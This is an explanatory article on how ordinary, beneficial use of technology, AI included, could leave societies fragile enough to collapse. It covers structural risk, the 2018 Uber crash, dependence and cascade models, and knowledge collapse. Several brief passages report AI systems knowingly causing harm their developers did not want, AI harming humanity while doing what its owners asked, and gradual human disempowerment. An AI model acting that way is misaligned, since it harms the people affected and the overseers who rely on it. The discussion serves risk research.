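# Societal collapse from the ordinary use of technology

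## What the scenario claims, and how it differs from accident and misuse

Societal collapse from the ordinary use of technology is a scenario in the study of catastrophic risk. In it, people adopt useful technologies, and the adoption leaves their society so weak that it can no longer run its institutions or meet its members' basic needs. "Ordinary use" means wide use of a technology for its intended, beneficial purpose, without malice or malfunction. The scenario concerns technology in general, from payment systems and power grids to smartphones and artificial intelligence (AI).

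The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, illustrate this kind of effect with the European railway system before 1914. The continental powers planned to move their armies by rail, on interlocking timetables that left little room for a partial or delayed call-up, so a government had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. Even a government that only wanted to defend itself had a reason to move early, and its neighbours had a reason to fear that it would. On this reading, the railways helped to bring on the First World War and to widen it, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. Soldiers also did the killing, on orders, so the example shows at most that a working technology can make a disaster more likely,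 which is a much smaller claim than that the use of technology could bring a society down.

### Degrees of collapse, and three routes to it

Writers use "collapse" for events of very different sizes. A disruption is a severe interruption that people repair, such as a blackout that ends when engineers restart the grid. Societal collapse is a large, lasting loss of a society's institutions, population or ability to meet basic needs. In an unrecoverable collapse, the survivors never rebuild because they have lost the knowledge, resources or organisation they would need. An existential catastrophe, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. One country can collapse beyond recovery without an existential catastrophe if other societies survive.

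A three-day network outage is evidence of disruption. Anyone who cites it as evidence that society could collapse also has to explain why repairs would fail, and for an existential catastrophe, why they would fail everywhere and permanently.

Dependence, the most familiar of the proposed routes, is reliance on a technology after the skills, equipment or institutions that could replace it have gone. A shop with no cash drawer, whose staff cannot add up a bill by hand, has to close when the card reader fails. Distraction is the loss of the attention that people and institutions need to notice and solve problems. A resident picks up her phone to read a notice about the local flood defences, watches videos for an hour, and never reads the notice. Coordination failure is an outcome that most participants would reject but none can change by acting alone. Parents who would all prefer a class without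 smartphones may each buy their child one, because the only child without a phone would miss the others' messages.

All three examples are deliberately trivial. People who take the scenario seriously think similar mechanisms operate at the scale of food supply, government and whole economies. David Manheim's fragile world hypothesis is one version of that claim.

### Misuse, accident and structure

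Most discussions of technological danger, and certainly most about AI, have divided risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is harm from people who use a technology unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. Accident risk is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus attention on the person or system that directly caused the harm, when the chain of causes is often much longer. They added structural risk, which is harm that arises because a technology changes the incentives and conditions under which competent, well-meaning people act. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

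One way to tell the three apart is to ask whether the risk would remain if one person had behaved better. If the would-be forger of the video decides against it, that forgery does not happen. If the engineer is more patient, competent or cautious, the car is less likely to crash. But if one general staff in 1914 had been calmer, speed would still have been an advantage because of the other powers' timetables. Similarly, if one parent refuses to give a child a smartphone, the child loses touch with the class while everyone else carries on as before.

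*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, extends the test from people to AI systems. It calls a harm structural only if the harm would not have been prevented merely by changing "one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls". (Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developer intended.) The paper also divides accidents into misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want, and mistakes, in which the system does not know that harm will follow. Both versions of the test depend on who counts as "one person". They make much less sense for people who can rewrite the rules than for people who act within them, because a prime minister, for example, can change everybody's position at once by banning a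 product.

The structural view covers two directions of influence. In the first, technology changes incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take their main example from nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after a first attack. If AI made it easy to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state could no longer count on its weapons surviving, and in a crisis even a government that only wanted to defend itself would feel pressure to escalate first. The resulting war could be fought without any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) similarly describes the structural risks of AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, as mostly theoretical so far.

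Incentives also change how people build and use technology. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, said that his country would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from fighting at machine speed. He knew that such weapons were accident-prone, but argued that competition could make them feel necessary anyway. Outside the military, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds a comparable pattern in past technological disasters, in which organisations underestimated or concealed risks, sometimes because they had an incentive to. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, new financial products gave firms both a motive and a means to hide risk.

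How people frame a risk affects which remedies they look for. Those who worry about misuse favour limits on access, review of sensitive research before publication, and punishment of offenders. For accidents, the usual remedies are technical, such as building systems whose workings engineers can inspect and that do not fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. Structural problems call for measures that change many people's behaviour at once, such as regulation, legal liability and treaties. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as proof that governments sometimes succeed at this. They write that success requires a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, technical means to monitor compliance, and credible punishment for violators. Within a country, the state can supply most of this if its regulators have the staff and skill, but there is no higher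 authority to do so between countries.

Companies cannot be expected to fill the gap unprompted. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, says AI developers have competitive incentives against precaution, while much of the harm falls on users and the wider public. It lists regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency requirements as measures that could shift the burden back to developers. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their safety plan for one AI developer, on the grounds that each risk tends to need its own solution, and that the solutions often require new norms or institutions, which a company is badly placed to create.

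### The dispute over the categories

Some authors treat structural risk as a third category alongside accident and misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) criticizes the common two-way split for neglecting structural risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment and "systemic" risk, and its systemic category includes the enfeeblement of people who come to depend on AI for mental work they used to do themselves. Kyle Kilian has built a framework around structural risk.

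*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, instead treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. For example, misuse has a structural cause when a propagandist abuses a language model that researchers may have released because of reputation and publishing norms. If every risk can be examined this way, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the danger from AI is structural, but one can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger and how much changing them would reduce it. The post does accept that some harms involve neither malice nor incompetence. Its example is climate change, which was caused by fossil fuels being used as intended.

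In a later comment, the post's author went further and doubted that the label was useful, since it mostly adds "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often all three at once. A case could be called structural when incentives are "mostly" the cause, but nobody has said how to measure "mostly".

The machine-learning researcher Krueger (2023) objects instead to the older pair of terms in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He argues that "accident" suggests nobody could have foreseen the harm, which excuses developers who should have known better. He also argues that "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and the usual culprit is a somewhat selfish person who accepts a little extra risk to everyone for a large private gain. He thinks the large majority of existential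 risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He recommends *Clarifications* as a primer, although that post rejects such statements about proportions.

Several readers replied that Krueger had misunderstood the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that everyone calls the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, yet people still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded like an excuse, because it implies that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when the incentives push against care. John Wentworth observed that industrial accidents typically come from painfully obvious risks that nobody mitigated. Seb Farquhar thought the two positions were compatible, because harm that is negligent but unintended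 falls somewhere between accident and misuse. Others suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness", but Rob Bensinger warned that researchers who do not feel reckless at work would assume the word referred to someone else.

In the most useful exchange, Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a way of telling newcomers that an AI system might kill people even though its builders never wanted it to. He noted that the official inquiry into the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. Yet he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover every case. For example, two countries at war might each tell an AI system to help them win, and humanity might die in the crossfire. The systems would have done what their owners wanted, and neither country need have been a villain.

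Much of this disagreement is about the connotations of a word, and people who disagree about those can agree on everything else. Byrnes's concession is different because it identifies a kind of case that is neither accident nor misuse, and ordinary deployment is a case of that kind. The structural label is still ambiguous. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as those where "no single agent is at fault", which is the implication that had bothered Shah two years earlier. They add that their four areas of risk overlap and do not cover everything.

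### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car fitted with Uber's self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Two months later, Fortune (2018) reported investigators' preliminary findings that the sensors had detected her about six seconds before impact but automatic braking was disabled. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash as their main example of the effect of incentives. By their account, engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* repeats the story but wrongly states that a passenger died.

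Nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report makes the case more complicated and more instructive.

As an accident, the crash can be explained by a bad specification, which the software largely followed. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk. It labelled her by turns a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. It detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had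 built in that delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car's factory-fitted Volvo braking system was also off, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

Misuse fits least well, though it partly applies. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone against company rules. She was looking at the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. However, she meant no harm and did not tell the car to do any.

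A structural account starts the previous autumn, when Uber cut the number of operators per car from two to one so that it could put more test cars on the road. The company had no safety division, seldom checked the video of its operators at work, and did not adequately guard against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually gets things right. Arizona did little to supervise the tests. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so in that sense a change in one person's behaviour would have been enough. But in the ten months or so to February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. With a different operator that night, Herzberg might well have lived, but the risk from the whole fleet would have stayed much the same. The one-person test therefore gives different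 results for an event and for a risk, and the structural argument is about risks.

Whether the case is structural is also open to question. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and worked with Volvo to make the Volvo brakes run alongside its own system. Uber and Volvo could make these changes by themselves. The NTSB's findings are stronger evidence of a poor safety culture at Uber than of a market that left the firm no choice.

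Lawyers have a finer scale for the same facts. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five categories, in descending order: intent; oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect; recklessness, where the person knows harm is possible; negligence, where the person should have known; and accident, where nobody could have been expected to know. Nobody at Uber intended a death or knew that one would follow, which rules out the first two. Accident in the strict sense is also hard to defend. Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely, but the software did not account for them. Based on the NTSB's findings, Uber's conduct was somewhere around negligence, and perhaps recklessness, since the agency says the company failed to manage a risk it had anticipated.

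The criminal proceedings had a narrower result, with only one conviction. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019), who reviewed the evidence because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to react in an instant. The person convicted was the last one in the causal chain, much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint about the older framings would suggest.

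### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The legal ladder grades what particular people knew. It helps less when thousands of people each make a sensible choice and the danger lies in the total. For that, three legal scholars borrowed a tool from the study of natural disasters. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, complain that research on existential risk has concentrated on spectacular events which could kill everyone directly, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Civilisations, they argue, can also fail in slower and more tangled ways, and they call these failures "boring apocalypses". Their formula is:

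risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society itself, in its technology, economy, laws or habits. Exposure is how much the two come into contact. An earthquake, for example, is a hazard that threatens people only if their buildings can fall down (vulnerability) and stand in an earthquake zone (exposure). According to a note in the paper, the formula shows how the three relate and is not a mathematically valid equation. The same terms have since entered official use. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report for the United Nations disaster-risk office that applies them to global catastrophes.

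A hypothetical city of one million people has a digital payment system with a 2 percent chance each year of failing for a week. In the formula, exposure is the share of residents who rely on the system, and vulnerability is the share of those who would go without food or medicine if it stopped. At first a fifth of the city uses it, and nine in ten of those users keep some cash. Years later nearly everyone uses it, and many shops no longer take cash.

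| | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability | Risk (expected share of residents harmed per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early adoption | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| Full adoption | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| Full adoption, system twice as reliable | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0045 |

The hazard is the same in the first two rows, but the risk is more than 22 times higher in the second. Nothing went wrong in between; people found the system convenient. The last row matters because new technologies are often promoted as failing less than the old ones. In that row, engineers halve the failure rate, but the city's risk is still more than eleven times its original level.

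Simple multiplication probably also understates the problem. When the system fails in the early years, 20,000 residents are in trouble and 980,000 can help them. After full adoption, 450,000 are in trouble. Help that is easily enough for the smaller number may be wholly inadequate for the larger, and a disruption would begin to turn into a collapse around the point where help is no longer enough. Nobody knows where that threshold lies for a real society, and the formula does not give it.

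Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they come about. Some are inherent in being human, such as the need for food and air. Others are passive, arising from a failure to act, or intentional, as when an intelligence service keeps a software flaw secret in order to exploit it later. Most of what ordinary deployment produces would fall under their remaining category, active vulnerability, which is a by-product of things people do for other reasons. Their examples are centralised power grids built to similar designs and a world that lives on a few uniform staple crops. They match this category to negligence in law, but the fit is awkward because a farmer who plants the best available variety has not been negligent, and the weakness appears only when most other farmers plant it too.

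They argue that policy aimed only at hazards may bring "symbolic" safety. A government could prevent one pandemic after another while its society grew more fragile. They recommend adaptation alongside prevention, with laws and institutions that make societies more resilient to any shock. They acknowledge that people often accept exposure knowingly. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans, aware that the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. People stay in other disaster-prone cities, such as Tehran and San Francisco, for reasons of culture, history, identity or economy.

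Liu and colleagues still include the hazard in their formula. It can be minor, or consist of many small events that nobody notices, but they insist that a vulnerability cannot become a catastrophe without some outside trigger. This fits dependence well, since a shop without a cash drawer does fine until the card reader fails. It fits distraction and coordination failure less well, because either could do its damage when nothing breaks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), for instance, describes a loss of human influence that needs no deliberate scheme or power grab, only companies, states and individuals who keep finding AI worth adopting.

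## The argument that useful technologies make a society fragile

Dependence has the most developed theory of the three proposed routes to collapse. The theory grew out of a thought experiment in which *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are inventions that do good, and grey balls are inventions with mixed effects. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, but people cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent things. The hypothesis is that continued development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing harm, countries cannot reliably act together,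 and people's motives vary widely. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's examples include home biology tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions, and weapons that give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. Another example, closer to ordinary deployment, is a profitable process whose side effects are disastrous for the whole world and hard to regulate. In each case, one particular kind of technology causes the damage.

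Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that a society could collapse even if the urn held no black balls. White and grey balls could accumulate until the society that relies on them is fragile, meaning that it fails badly under shocks nobody designed it for. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is nearly certain. In his earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), the shock needed for collapse also gets smaller over time.

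Manheim's main example is farming. A traditional farm needed a family to run it, a blacksmith to make ploughs and horseshoes, and animals to pull the ploughs. Losing any of these would eventually have stopped the work, but the farm had few such dependencies, substitutes existed, and a farmer in trouble could borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips, an internet connection and software on distant servers. If the servers go down, a maize grower may be unable to run the irrigation, and a dairy farmer may not know how much feed is left. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not critical yet, but that dependence is growing and farmers can lose the ability to use their old backups.

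Collapse is almost certain eventually if its yearly risk stays above some fixed level greater than zero, so part of the hypothesis is less dramatic than it sounds. A constant risk of 0.1 percent a year gives a 63 percent chance of collapse over a thousand years, even if society becomes no more fragile. The distinctive claim is that useful technologies raise the yearly risk, and that claim depends on several conditions.

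### What would have to be true

Manheim names three assumptions and accepts that the hypothesis fails if any one of them is false. One is that at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport, will keep trading resilience for efficiency. New technologies that favoured robustness in every critical system would refute this. Some technologies already favour robustness. Distributed computing, for example, which spreads work over many machines so that the loss of one matters little, arguably improves both efficiency and robustness.

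He also assumes that economic growth will keep absorbing people's effort and leave little to spare. The engineer Eric Drexler has described a future so rich that society could easily afford robustness. That would make this assumption false too, unless fiercer competition used up the surplus. The assumption Manheim considers most critical is that weak points are hard to find in advance. If simulation or mathematical proof made them easy to find, people could fix each one with a specific backup and would not need general resilience.

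These assumptions lead only to fragile systems, and Manheim adds three preconditions for fragility to end in collapse. One is that people cannot go back to something simpler. Farmers scrap old equipment, and techniques disappear when older workers leave. Even software is hard to reverse, because an old program may run only in an emulator on a new machine, and the old machine is hard to build once its production line has gone. Manheim imagines two network protocols that each need the other to start. Engineers set up the first before the dependence existed, so the network runs well. After a complete shutdown, though, they could not restart it without sending copies of the old version by post to every site, and by then the postal service might depend on the network. A society that kept its older methods working, and kept people who could use them, would not meet this precondition.

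The argument also requires failures to be rare. Engineers may then build four or five steps past the last safe point before anything breaks. If failures were frequent, people would notice the problem while going back was still possible, though difficult. Evidence that problems regularly appear early would therefore count against the hypothesis.

Finally, failures must spread or coincide. A cascading failure spreads because other systems depend on the one that failed. A common-mode failure is a single fault that disables several systems at once because they share a component or method. Manheim accepts that without either of these, several large systems would be vanishingly unlikely to fail together.

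### The arithmetic of essential parts

The simplest version of the argument is a formula. Suppose a system has N parts and needs all of them. Each part fails in a given year with probability F, so it survives with probability 1 − F. If the parts fail independently, the chance that all of them survive is (1 − F) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that the system fails is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − F)^N

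Manheim gives the more general form, in which each part has its own failure rate. If a system has 50 parts and each fails in 1 percent of years, the system fails in about 39 percent of years. That is less than the sum of the parts' failure rates, 50 percent, but far more than the 1 percent rate of any single part.

Giving every part a backup can reduce this risk. If a part and its backup each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, both will fail in only one year in 10,000. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a shared bug, both will fail in about one year in 1,000.

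| Arrangement of 50 essential parts | Chance of system failure per year |
|---|---|
| No backups | 39% |
| One independent backup for each part | 0.5% |
| One backup each, a tenth of failures shared | 5% |
| Two backups each, a tenth of failures shared by all three | 4.9% |

The shared failures cancel most of the benefit of the backups, and adding a second set of backups barely helps. These failures also affect the risk much more than the number of parts does. With fully independent backups, a system could have about 540 essential parts and be only as risky as the system of 50 in the third row. Reducing that system to 25 parts would halve its risk, while eliminating the shared causes would cut it by about nine-tenths.

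Failures are more dangerous to a society when they are correlated. Suppose a thousand farms each have a 1 percent chance of failing in any year. If they fail independently, about ten fail each year and the other 990 can help. If they all rely on the same server, they all fail together about once a century, and no neighbours are left to help. The expected number of failed farms per year is the same in both cases, but only the shared dependence could plausibly lead to collapse.

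A shared method can create a common weakness even in products from different suppliers. Manheim's example is Spectre, a group of closely related security flaws in computer processors. To save time, modern chips guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. Every processor that used this technique was vulnerable.

Engineers know about such problems, and many of their systems are very reliable. Manheim concedes that modern computer networks are not fragile, because their designers planned for failure. But he argues that they planned for the failures they expected, and often bought only enough backups to meet a chosen reliability target. Backups in engineered systems are also usually almost identical to the originals, whereas many different species can fill the same role in an ecosystem. Programmers can write several independent versions of the same program, but they rarely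 do, and they normally replace duplicated code with a single shared function. People can still step in when machines fail, although automation leaves fewer of them able to do so.

This reply shows that redundancy has limits, but a 5 percent risk is still much lower than 39 percent. The formula also doesn't show that risk rises over time. If a system doubles its essential parts while engineers halve the failure rate of each, the total risk stays at about 39 percent. Whether complexity grows faster than reliability improves in practice is a factual question, and Manheim supports his answer mostly with examples.

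The sociologist Charles Perrow had made a similar argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which Manheim cites. He thought serious accidents were unavoidable, or "normal", in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully anticipate and are so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. He warned that added safety devices could create new interactions and hence new ways to fail. Manheim extends the worry from the particular installations Perrow wrote about, such as nuclear plants, to whole economies.

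### Why interdependent networks break down abruptly

The formula treats a system as failed as soon as one part fails. Real networks usually lose some parts and carry on, so the more interesting question is how much they can lose. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published in 2010, modelled two networks that keep each other running. One consists of power stations and the other of computers that control them. Every station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the station for electricity. Links within each network are random. A station or computer works only while its partner works and while it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. The cascade then runs as follows:

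1. A random share of the power stations fails, and their computers stop too.
2. With those stations missing, the power network splits into pieces. Stations outside the largest piece stop, and so do their computers.
3. The computer network, now missing more of its members, splits in different places, because its links follow a different pattern. Computers outside its largest piece stop, and their power stations go down with them.
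4. The power network splits again, and the failures pass back and forth until a round causes no new ones.

The table shows the outcomes calculated from the model's equations for networks whose nodes (stations or computers) have an average of four links each.

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working at the end, single network | Still working at the end, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
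| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

A single network would shrink gradually and disappear only once 75 percent of its nodes had failed. The pair still has more than a third of its nodes working after an initial failure of 38 percent, but none after 39 percent. In general, a single random network with an average of k links per node survives if more than 1/k of its nodes escape the initial damage, while a pair needs more than 2.4554/k. At that threshold, about 1.2564/k of the pair's nodes still work, and slightly more damage reduces this to zero.

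The reason lies in a short equation. Let p be the share of nodes that escape the initial damage and S the share still working at the end. The chance that at least one of a node's links leads to the working cluster is 1 − e^(−kS). For a single network,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

For a pair, each node needs such a link in its own network and its partner needs one in the other, so the factor appears twice:

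S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

When S is small, the factor in brackets is roughly kS. In a single network, halving the cluster therefore halves the support its members receive, and even a tiny cluster can sustain itself. In a pair of networks, halving the cluster cuts the support to a quarter. Below a certain size the cluster cannot sustain itself, so it cannot shrink smoothly to nothing.

The breakdown can also seem to be ending when it isn't. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated networks of 128,000 nodes almost exactly at the threshold, where the cascade slows down greatly. Some of the networks settled with a large working cluster, while others went on to fall apart completely.

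They also found that interdependent networks in which a few hubs have very many links are more vulnerable to random failures than those with the same average number of links spread evenly. A single network with such hubs resists random failures well, because most failures miss the hubs. In an interdependent pair, however, a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network and stop working when that node does.

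The model leaves out most of what people do in an emergency. Nobody repairs a station, starts a generator or runs anything by hand, and every node depends completely on its partner. The sudden collapse depends largely on that last assumption. Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin later found that the breakdown becomes gradual again when the coupling between the networks is weak enough, a result that *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites. A power station that its staff can run without the computer is therefore worth more than its own output, because enough such stations would make the breakdown gradual. For the same reason, losing manual methods is more serious than it looks while the computers are working.

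### Who pays for resilience

Manheim argues that firms will pay for some independence, but too little, because resilience is a public good that benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. A firm can lose no more than its own existence, so it has no financial reason to account for the damage its failure would do to everyone else.

A hypothetical factory has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year. Its loss would cost the owner $100 million and other businesses $900 million. A second site would prevent these losses and cost the owner $5 million a year. The owner sensibly decides against it because it would save them only an expected $1 million a year, although it would save the economy as a whole an expected $10 million. The problem is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because nobody in the example is careless.

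Carmakers had bought metallic paint from various suppliers to protect themselves against shortages of components. When the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down a single pigment factory, they discovered that all of those suppliers got their pigment from it. Their backups shared a cause of failure, like those in the third row of the first table. Any one carmaker could perhaps have traced its suppliers' suppliers or paid for a second pigment plant, but its competitors would have enjoyed much of the benefit. Manheim also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, which found that 12 to 13 percent of their direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers one step further back.

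The pigment shortage is good evidence that competent buyers can miss a dependence, but weak evidence about collapse. Pigment is not essential to a car, let alone to a society, and a natural disaster triggered the shortage. The case would support the larger claim only if a similar bottleneck existed in food, power or medicine and people could not arrange a substitute in time.

Competition between suppliers can help because customers can turn to a rival when one firm fails, and some people compare markets to ecosystems for this reason. Manheim answers that global markets are consolidating, that economies of scale can leave one firm supplying everybody, and that the large banks of 2007 created shared risk although they were diversified businesses. The pigment case suggests a further limit, because buyers had a choice of paint suppliers and it did not help. Competition protects buyers only if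 the competitors depend on different things, which buyers cannot learn by comparing prices. But the argument does not show that resilience must stay underprovided, because states routinely pay for public goods or require firms to supply them.

### When failures are too rare to teach

A more hopeful view is that small failures make large ones less likely, because people find out why things broke and improve the next version. Manheim accepts this, but argues that this learning stops if firms prevent most small failures. Without failures to bring reviews, money and attention, the system goes on growing more complex until something much larger fails. He calls this a "complexity overhang". Moderate spending on reliability could then be worse than it seems, because it removes the warnings and leaves the underlying danger in place.

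The idea is plausible but depends on narrow conditions. Firms have to spend enough on reliability to make failures rare, but not enough to make them harmless. People also have to learn only from actual breakdowns, even though they could study near misses or test their systems deliberately. They do sometimes neglect these less harmful warnings, as Uber did before the Tempe crash, but better management could have corrected that. Manheim doesn't measure how often such warnings go unused across an economy.

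Even a complete breakdown would not necessarily end humanity. Manheim thinks some self-sufficient group with enough genetic diversity to continue would probably survive a near-total collapse of the food supply. He fears that the collapse would be slow enough for desperate people to find such groups and fight them for supplies, and that a more connected world would offer fewer places to hide. This step from collapse to extinction is much more speculative than the network model. *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a weaker version of the hypothesis. In this version, collapse is not inevitable but could still matter as much as extinction, because rebuilding a technological society even once would be very difficult and each further attempt might be harder.

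### Losing the knowledge to go back

People can rebuild a broken system, or manage without it, only if someone still knows how. Manheim says that techniques disappear as older workers leave, but he does not model the process. Two theoretical models of "knowledge collapse" cover it, both with AI as the technology people rely on. Knowledge collapse is a loss of shared knowledge, which could contribute to societal collapse but is distinct from it.

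Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, observes that language models tend to produce common views of a subject and omit unusual ones. He represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve with long tails. In each round, 25 simulated people decide whether to learn something and how. They can pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, which represents reading a book or visiting an archive, or pay less for an AI sample, which always falls within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre. Public knowledge is the curve estimated from the latest 100 samples. People earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, and they use past results to judge which kind of sample is worth buying. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that the spread of existing public knowledge is the full range of possible knowledge.

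Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was larger when AI samples, which cover only part of the truth, were cheaper. After nine generations it was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20 percent cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. (Peterson describes the last gap as 3.2 times the first, but the paper's figures make it about 4.4 times.)

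Under some conditions in the model, this does not happen. If people quickly notice that unusual knowledge has become valuable, they pay for it and the gap shrinks. If the AI covers two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. Without generational turnover, public knowledge loses some of its tails and then stays stable, because the collapse progresses only when newcomers do not know what their predecessors knew.

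Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask instead why people would stop adding to shared knowledge. They assume that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is common to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms, concerns one case and is useless without general knowledge. Effort produces both. A programmer who tracks down a strange bug does so to repair her own system, but she also learns something that could help others. She receives almost none of that wider benefit, so if an AI system gives her accurate advice about her own case, she reasonably makes less effort and the community learns less.

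General knowledge also goes out of date, because new diseases and new software keep appearing. In the model, the stock of general knowledge X (strictly, the precision with which the community knows the current state of the world) changes from one period to the next like this:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

Here, e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much their effort adds, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. More accurate AI lowers e. Less general knowledge also lowers e, because effort on one's own case is less useful when the background knowledge is poor, and this second effect creates the feedback.

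The feedback becomes a trap if people respond strongly enough to incentives. Economists call this responsiveness the elasticity of effort, ε. When X is small, the knowledge that goes out of date each period is proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, so effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is greater than 4, effort shrinks faster than the losses it has to replace as X falls, and a small stock of knowledge dwindles to nothing. With an elasticity of 4, a 10 percent fall in the reward for effort would cut effort by about a third.

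Below that value, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge, but the stock still recovers to a stable positive level from any starting point above zero. Above it, a community keeps most of its general knowledge if it starts above a tipping point and loses all of it otherwise. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a critical accuracy the community loses all its general knowledge however much it started with. As in the interdependent networks, the healthy state disappears abruptly at a threshold.

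More accurate AI makes people better off up to a point, because better advice outweighs the loss of shared knowledge, but beyond that point it makes them worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a policy that would suspend AI recommendations until general knowledge had recovered and then cap their accuracy permanently. They find that pooling human knowledge more widely always helps, although the critical accuracy rises only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool. Pooling everything in one place could bring back the problem of shared dependence. Using a related model, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues found in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one worsens learning on at least one subject.

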